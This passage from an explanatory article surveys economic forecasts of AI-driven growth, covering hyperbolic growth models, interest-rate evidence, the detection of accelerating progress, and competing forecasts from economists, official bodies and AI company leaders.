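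David Roodman, of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, returned to the hyperbola in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Earlier fits treated every departure from the curve as measurement error. Roodman's model lets chance affect growth itself, so a lucky or unlucky century changes output in all later ones. Fitted to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Roodman took this as a sign, rather than a literal forecast, that the economy's long-run growth is unstable and that the fairly steady growth of the past two centuries may not continue.

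Critics mainly object that the early data are unreliable and that growth may not have accelerated smoothly. Nobody counted the world's population or output in antiquity, and most early output figures multiply a guess about population by an assumed income close to subsistence. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in 2020 that without these figures the evidence for smooth acceleration is weak, and that a single large change around the industrial revolution explains the data at least as well. On this reading, history shows that growth can jump, but it doesn't provide a trend of smooth acceleration to extrapolate.

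The slowdown since about 1960 is harder to reconcile with an approaching singularity. World output grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1960s and by around 3 percent in recent years, whereas on a hyperbola the growth rate would have doubled each time the number of years left before the singularity halved. In Roodman's model, the slowdown can be due to chance. A participant in the online discussion of Nordhaus's article objects that the model leaves out the tendency of fast or slow growth to last, and that including it would delay the projected explosion by at least 20 to 40 years. The commenter also suspects that population growth drove the earlier acceleration and will not do so again.

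### Interest rates and share prices

History can only extend what has already happened, but bond prices depend on what investors expect. In January 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that investors who expected a singularity would push up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Lenders would demand a higher return in both cases. The standard formula is

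r = ρ + γ · g + p

where r is the real interest rate, ρ the rate at which people discount the future, γ the coefficient of relative risk aversion, g the growth of consumption and p the yearly risk of extinction. If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the rate is 3 percent. Growth of 20 percent would raise it to 21 percent, and a 5 percent yearly risk of extinction would add another 5 points. The benign version and the extinction version push rates in the same direction, so the test works without knowing which of them investors expect.

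Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also found that long-term real rates tend to be higher in countries and periods for which forecasters expect faster growth. When they wrote, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 1.5 percent. They concluded that investors did not expect either kind of transformative AI within 30 years.

By 2025 the same bonds paid about 2.5 percent. The argument implies a rise like this one-point increase if investors had started to take a singularity more seriously, but tighter monetary policy and heavy government borrowing can also explain it. In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for a closer link between AI and interest rates by studying bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple economic model, this means that investors lowered their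 expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely, perhaps because the new AI model was less impressive than they had feared or hoped.

Rates also react less to a possible singularity than the formula suggests. A bond that pays 100 dollars in 30 years is worth almost nothing to its owner if by then everyone is dead or so rich that 100 dollars hardly matters. A 10 percent chance of either outcome therefore takes about 10 percent off the bond's price today, which raises its annual yield by only 0.35 percentage points. A 25 percent chance adds about one point, and a 50 percent chance adds 2.3. Low rates in 2023 were thus good evidence that investors did not regard a singularity as nearly certain, but investors could have thought it 10 percent likely without visibly raising rates.

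| Chance that the payment is worthless in 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 26% | 1 point |
| 50% | 2.3 points |

Markets can also be wrong. Someone who foresees extinction has trouble profiting from it, because the gain arrives when nobody can spend it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that such a person could borrow and spend now, and that anyone who bets on higher rates gains as soon as other investors change their minds, long before the event. This works for patient, well-funded investors. But few households can borrow large sums, and a trader who bet against bonds ten years too early would probably have lost their job before the bet succeeded.

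The formula also assumes that richer people value an extra dollar much less. If a singularity brought new goods that people wanted badly, they might still value extra money highly, and rates would rise less. Workers who expected machines to take their jobs would have a strong reason to save while they still earned wages, which would lower rates. Long-term yields could therefore stay modest even if many people expected explosive growth.

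Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to value them. In the simplest model, without extinction risk, the price of the whole stock market as a multiple of yearly dividends is

1 / (ρ + (γ − 1) · g)

If γ is 1, expected growth cancels out and the multiple is 100. If γ is 2, the multiple is 33 at 2 percent growth and below 5 at 20 percent. With γ above 1, investors who expected a singularity should pay less for each dollar of present dividends, so a booming stock market is not a sign that they expect one. High prices for the makers of AI chips show only that investors expect those companies to earn large profits.

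### How early an observer could know

Some of these methods might work better with faster and more precise data. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated in October how soon even an ideal observer could tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements to AI arrive at random times. Each one multiplies AI's ability by the same factor, and in an explosion each also makes the next arrive sooner. They illustrated this with central estimates from Chan and colleagues, in which λ − β is 0.39 and AI's ability at first doubles about every 4.5 months. If progress were perfectly smooth, ability would become infinite after about 17 months.

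The observer sees every improvement as it happens, knows how often improvements came at the start, and knows how much each would speed up the next if an explosion had begun. After a certain number of improvements, the observer must decide once whether an explosion has begun, with at most a 5 percent chance of error in either direction.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left | Range of time left (5th to 95th percentile) |
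|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 to 2.8 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 8 days | 2 to 19 days |

An observer can recognise the explosion with more than half of the time still to go if progress consists of many small steps, but only when it is almost over if progress consists of a few large ones. If each improvement doubled AI's capability, AI would already be 512 times as capable as at the start by the time the observer could be confident that progress was speeding up.

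The reason is that random gaps between improvements hide a small change in their average. Let ℓ be the proportional increase in pace that each improvement brings. For small ℓ, the number of improvements needed at 5 percent error is about

n = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

If each improvement speeds up progress by one-eighth as much, the observer needs four times as many improvements to decide. Together they add up to only half as much total progress, so the decision comes earlier in the explosion.

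Real observers would do worse because they see model releases, papers and benchmark scores instead of the improvements themselves, and they don't know when an explosion started or what the original pace was. Li and colleagues suggest, without proof, that an unknown starting pace alone would require about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the size of the acceleration is also unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of observations is enough for every case. Li and colleagues describe their dates as illustrations, not forecasts.

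Output statistics are noisier still. Suppose US growth varies at random by about 2 percentage points from year to year, and a statistician knows that the economy follows either steady growth of 2 percent or the Type II path from the first section, on which output becomes infinite after 50 years. With annual figures, it takes about 29 years to tell the two apart with a 5 percent chance of error, by which time growth on the Type II path is nearly 5 percent. If output instead becomes infinite after ten years from the same starting point, the statistician needs figures through the eighth year, which leaves two years before the singularity.

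Forecasters who knew that an explosion had begun would still not know when it would end. In the model by Li and colleagues, the uncertainty about the remaining time shrinks only as fast as the remaining time. If each improvement doubles AI's ability, the time left is on average 4.2 times the current doubling time, but it could easily be as little as 2.1 times or as much as 7.1 times. A government that needed twelve months to prepare, and wanted a 95 percent chance of finishing in time, would have to start while AI was still taking at least 5.6 months to double its ability. The illustration begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so even a government that started immediately would have less than a 95 percent chance.

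## Forecasts of growth and why they disagree

Neither the national accounts nor AI benchmarks can yet show which path the economy is on, so governments and investors depend on forecasts. The highest estimates of what AI will add to yearly growth are more than a hundred times the lowest.

### From a fraction of a point to yearly doublings

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, published the best-known low estimate that year. 梁 (2026), in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, explains his method, which uses a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. A new technology raises economy-wide productivity by the share of work it affects multiplied by the average cost saving on that work. If AI affected 5 percent of all work and made it 13 percent cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.65 percent. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years,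 or less than 0.07 percentage points a year, compared with normal growth of 1 to 1.5 percent a year. GDP would rise a little more, because firms would also buy more equipment. *Umělá inteligence nastupuje, ale k 15procentnímu růstu má daleko*, an article in the Czech newspaper e15, puts his GDP estimate at just under 1 percent over the decade.

Official forecasters are only slightly more optimistic. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget projections for the US Congress, expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). The International Monetary Fund's range for world growth is 0.1 to 0.8 points a year, and the Dallas Fed's estimate for the United States is 0.3 points. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela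 and colleagues, 2026) cites an OECD estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 points for countries highly exposed to AI.

People who build AI expect far more growth. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year, though Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) gives his range as 10 to 20. He also said, according to e15, that there is no scientific way to calculate such numbers. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects bolder claims. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more this decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, although one doubling over the decade would require only 7 percent a year.

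Elon Musk endorsed Douglas's post, but his own forecast for next year is milder: he guesses that AI will raise US growth from 2 to about 4 percent, according to the Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*. Some simulations give results between the company leaders' forecasts and the official ones. In the simulation in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, for example, world output grows by 12 percent a year once AI does 40 percent of all tasks, even with extra obstacles to automation.

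| Forecaster | Date | Horizon | Forecast | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu | 2024 | Ten years | Adds less than 0.1 points a year to productivity growth | Share of work affected times cost saving |
| Congressional Budget Office | 2026 | Ten years | Adds 0.1 points a year to productivity growth | Budget projection |
| OECD | 2025 | Ten years | Adds 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth | Model of exposure to AI |
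| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | 2025–26 | 2045 to 2049 | 2.5% a year, or 3.5% if AI progress is rapid | Survey |
| Elon Musk | September 2026 | 2027 | About 4% | Guess |
| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | 10 to 15 years | 4 to 5% as a reasonable baseline | Argument from growth theory |
| Anthropic Institute | September 2026 | 2030 | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% | Model of tasks, without probabilities |
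| Epoch AI | 2025 | When AI does 40% of tasks | 12%, worldwide | Simulation |
| Dario Amodei | 2026 | No fixed date | 10 to 15% | Judgement |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 2024 | End of the decade | 30% or more | Essay on AI progress |
| Sholto Douglas | 2026 | 2030s | "Economic doublings" | Social media post |

The first three rows give what AI would add to growth, and the others give total growth. A low growth forecast is not always reassuring. O'Neill and colleagues quote the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who mainly expects growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly dies.

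### The Anthropic Institute's model

The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios for the years to 2030 put most of this range into one model. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe it and offer an online version in which anyone can change the assumptions. The model treats the economy as a large set of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history, and derives the gain in total factor productivity from four numbers:

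productivity gain ≈ labour share × reach × use × gain per task

Reach is the share of workers' tasks that AI can affect, and use is the share of occasions when people actually use it for those tasks. The gain per task is in logarithms, so 0.8 means the work goes 2.2 times as fast. In the extreme scenario for 2030, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14 percent. The full model gives 13.4 percent, because tasks are complements and those that become cheaper get less weight. In the modest scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.7 percent, which is close to Acemoglu's estimate.

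This is essentially Acemoglu's multiplication with different inputs. The gain in the extreme scenario is 20 times as large as in the modest one, although reach, use and gain per task are each 2.5 to 3 times as large. Because the three are multiplied, a forecaster who is somewhat more optimistic about each predicts a very different economy.

Higher productivity raises the return on capital, so investors add machines and computing power, and GDP rises by more than productivity. In the model, only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of US workers, are directly exposed to AI. As AI takes over some of their tasks, firms need fewer of these workers. Their pay falls too slowly to keep them all employed, so some lose their jobs and need time to find work elsewhere.

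| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Survey of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% | 44% |
| Share of occasions on which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% | 47% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% | +8.6% |
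| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% | +0.6% |
| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% | +6.4% |
| Labour share, now 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% | 57.2% |
| Unemployment, now 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

The 15.4 percent figure is for the final year only. Growth in the extreme scenario averages just under 7 percent a year from 2024 to 2030. Growth would slow again once AI had spread through cognitive work, because most of it comes from the spread itself. AI also speeds up research in the model, but this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, since research still depends on physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues state that the model cannot produce a singularity. It leaves out advances in robots and some of the feedback between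 research and automation.

All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI in use for about 1.4 percent of workers' tasks. By 2030 this share reaches 4 percent in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. The scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027, so ordinary growth this year and next would be little evidence of which one is right.

The effects on workers depend on inputs that nobody has measured well. If pay in cognitive occupations adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, it would fall by 42 percent and few of these workers would lose their jobs. If pay hardly adjusted, it would stay slightly above its path without AI, but 24 percent of these workers would be unemployed. The supply of capital matters just as much. If investors were slow to add capital, average wages in the extreme scenario would end up 9 percent below their path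 without AI. If capital were available without limit at today's return, average wages would end up 30 percent above it.

The last column of the table comes from a survey of 10,980 US adults in August 2026. It asked which of eight tasks AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers or assist them, and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. The questions did not mention GDP, so Korinek and colleagues put the answers into the model to calculate growth. The median respondent expects AI to master six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expects people to use it for only 40 percent of what it can do. Thirty-nine percent expect AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, while 40 percent think it never will. About 30 percent expect AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it. The growth figure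 is less representative than the sample size suggests, because only 3,259 people answered every question used to calculate it.

The institute belongs to a company that sells AI and benefits if investors expect large effects. The model also uses the company's records of how people work with Claude to estimate AI's present reach and, in the modest scenario, the share of use that replaces workers. The gain per task was the clearest chance to exaggerate, but even the extreme scenario assumes that tasks go 2.2 times as fast in 2030, while Anthropic's own estimate from conversations with Claude implies about five times. The formulas are standard, and two of the five authors, Korinek and Jones, are among the leading economists in this field. For readers who distrust the publisher, the assumed levels of use in 2030 deserve the most scrutiny, because the company would benefit if use reached 60 percent.

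### Rapid AI progress and 3.5 percent growth

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents gave their overall forecasts, then forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, it outperforms all freelance software engineers, and robots can work in any home or factory in the world. An ability counts only if AI can use it as cheaply and reliably as people can. This scenario goes well beyond the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, which doesn't include capable robots.

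| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid AI progress (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5 to 7.1) |

The economists gave moderate progress a 47 percent chance and rapid progress 14 percent, but their overall growth forecast is only about half a percentage point above most official ones. They attributed this mainly to slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations, trade wars and the possibility that many people would stop working.

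Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the US economy to grow 3.5 percent a year, which is strong but not unprecedented. At that rate, output in 2050 would be 25 percent larger than in the overall forecast. The United States last grew that fast over a ten-year period from 1992 to 2001, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey of the same name. The institute also reports that some of the most optimistic respondents expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh every obstacle. A few doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure, since the economy might expand into space or the country might no longer exist.

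About 3 percent of the experts contacted completed the survey. The sample includes only two of the famous economists the researchers had hoped for, and the economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference. Medians also don't show the views of people who expect extreme outcomes. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges for the rapid scenario in 2050, the result was a 10 percent chance of growth above 8.4 percent.

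### The case against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas are harder to dismiss as sceptics, because they are "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in its abilities is already under way. They are also optimists by the standards of Karger's survey. But they consider growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely, and call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. They do not mean that figure as a ceiling or even a forecast, and they do not discuss the economy of 2080 or 2100.

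One way to judge growth forecasts is to think about levels of income instead of growth rates. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in 15 years expects growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Most people who answer the question this way would probably give much lower numbers, but what seems plausible to people today is weak evidence about a technology without precedent. Growth of 10 percent a year would multiply income fourfold in 15 years, and China has achieved this, although it could copy technology that already existed elsewhere.

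Moll and Imas agree that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. They argue that in practice it would take five things at once:

- fast automation across the whole economy
- continued high spending on the goods and services that machines produce
- buyers for the extra output, and firms willing to invest in producing it
- no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain
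- explosive technical progress because AI does the research

The second condition fails if the Baumol effect is strong. The third condition is missing from the Anthropic Institute's model, where mass unemployment does not reduce spending.

The fifth condition seems too strict for a short burst of growth. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth passes 15 percent with almost no contribution from faster research, because AI spreads so quickly through existing work. Explosive technical progress is needed only to sustain double-digit growth after that. The first condition is better supported. In the same scenario, if people used AI on 20 percent of occasions instead of 60, with reach and gain per task unchanged, the productivity gain by 2030 would be about 5 percent instead of 14.

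Moll and Imas have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They could win the bet and still be wrong about double-digit growth, for example if growth reached 12 percent in 2032. They also suggest that people at AI companies might expect too much growth because they generalise from changes in their own work to the whole economy, believe what suits them, or like the elegant mathematics of growth models. Economists could make a similar mistake by generalising from 150 years of steady growth.

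### Where the camps part

The economist Tom Cunningham, who compiled many of these forecasts, thinks the two sides mainly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by separating disagreement about the pace of AI progress from disagreement about its effects. They found that most of the disagreement about the long-run economy comes from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it. They also found more disagreement within each group than between the groups. *AI's phony war?*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, comments that the divide mostly vanishes when both sides have to make forecasts.

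Cunningham's list and Karger's survey differ partly because they cover different people. The list contains people, such as Amodei and Aschenbrenner, who published their views on AI and growth. The survey includes 27 people from AI companies who agreed to fill in a long questionnaire, and they may be more cautious than their chief executives. A median also gives little weight to a minority who expect explosive growth.

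The two surveys of the public show how much growth forecasts depend on the step from AI to GDP. When asked directly, the public expected growth of 2.4 percent a year from 2025 to 2029. Given the public's expectations about AI, the Anthropic Institute's model produces about 3.5 percent a year over roughly the same period and 5.3 percent at the end of it. The comparison is rough because the surveys covered different people about half a year apart, but it suggests that people who expect very capable AI do not necessarily expect the growth that a standard model derives from it.

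Adoption probably explains most of the disagreement about growth to 2030. The Princeton summary describes a survey of 6,000 executives by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. About 70 percent of their firms use AI, but the executives themselves use it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. They report little effect on productivity in the past three years but expect AI to double productivity growth in the next three. Korinek and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey that found only 18 percent of US firms using AI in late 2025, so estimates of adoption depend heavily on who is surveyed and how.

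Slow adoption delays gains but doesn't reduce their final size, so bottlenecks matter more in forecasts for 2050. Coey thinks they account for much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers. Economists expect rapid progress to bring a 25 percent gain by 2050. That is close to the 19 percent that Jones and Tonetti calculate for perfecting all cognitive work, even though Karger's scenario also includes robots that can work in any factory. Either the economists expect adoption to take more than 20 years, or they think people would still do many essential tasks even then.

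Researchers have also tried to bring the two camps closer to agreement. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. Participants estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100. The median was 5 percent among superforecasters and 25 percent among AI experts. Participants then read each other's arguments and could win prizes for predicting what the other group would say. Afterwards, the AI experts' median was still 25 percent, and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5 percent.

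In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to its satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either. The essay's author, who is sceptical of explosive growth, concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak. Economic models don't settle the matter, because growth explodes under some assumptions and stays ordinary under others, as in the simulations by Jones and Tonetti. People therefore keep the beliefs they started with, which come from a lifetime of experience almost unrelated to AI.

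Suppose both groups see evidence that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not. Someone who began with a 2.5 percent probability of explosive growth should move to about 5 percent, and someone who began at 25 percent should move to 40 percent. To move the first person to 25 percent, the evidence would have to be 13 times as likely if explosive growth were coming. No theoretical argument is that strong, but a year or two of US growth above 5 percent, without a recession to recover from, might be.

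### The record of past forecasts

Forecasts about AI itself have been consistently too cautious. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two surveys of AI researchers taken a year apart. The median date by which machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years closer, to 2116. Full automation also depends on firms adopting the technology, but the 69-year gap between the dates suggests that many respondents had no settled view of either.

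In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most and AI experts less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached 100 billion in July.

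So far, errors in forecasting AI revenue do not seem to have extended to GDP. Revenue of 100 billion dollars is about a third of 1 percent of US GDP, so even a large error about AI companies could have little effect on a forecast for the whole economy. According to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, economists at Goldman Sachs found that AI investment made "basically zero" difference to US growth in 2025. About three-quarters of the cost of a data centre goes on chips and other computer equipment, much of it from Asia, and GDP excludes imports. Asian hardware makers have gained the most from this spending. *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%* (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of the International Monetary Fund credits AI investment with supporting world growth.

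Investment raises output only while firms are spending, but the large forecasts depend on higher productivity. The Adam Smith Institute's *We don’t believe the productivity numbers about AI* quotes Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, as saying the productivity payoff "remains a forecast rather than an observation". Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, attributes the missing gains to companies using AI to cut costs instead of building new things. Faster growth in US labour productivity since 2024 has not ended the disagreement.

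Even if the economists in Karger's survey underestimated AI, correcting this would not have changed their growth forecasts much. They gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14 percent chance. If Todd's results had convinced them it was certain, their own answers imply that their forecast for 2025 to 2029 would have risen from 2.5 to 3.3 percent a year. To expect double-digit growth, they would also have to change their minds about what capable AI does to the economy, which Todd's record does not test. Few growth forecasts can be scored yet. The exception is Musk's forecast of 4 percent growth for 2027, for which the first results will be out early in 2028.

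### Scarcity in the forecasts

None of these forecasts includes an end to scarcity. Growth of 15 percent a year for a decade, the top of the range Moll and Imas cite for Amodei, would make people about four times as rich. That is less than the rise since Keynes wrote, which did not end scarcity. Something like the abundance of the benign singularity would require output to double every year, making it about 1,000 times as high after ten years. Douglas's post doesn't cover what such an economy would produce or who would want it. In the Bennett School of Public Policy article, Diane Coyle notes that almost all economic studies of AI look at productivity, and few address what the extra productivity is for.

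In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, cognitive work gets much cheaper, but capital and some kinds of labor become scarcer. The net return on capital rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent because firms want more machines and computing power than investors will supply at the old return. Pay in jobs such as construction and electrical work rises by a third because a richer economy needs more of that work and AI cannot do it.
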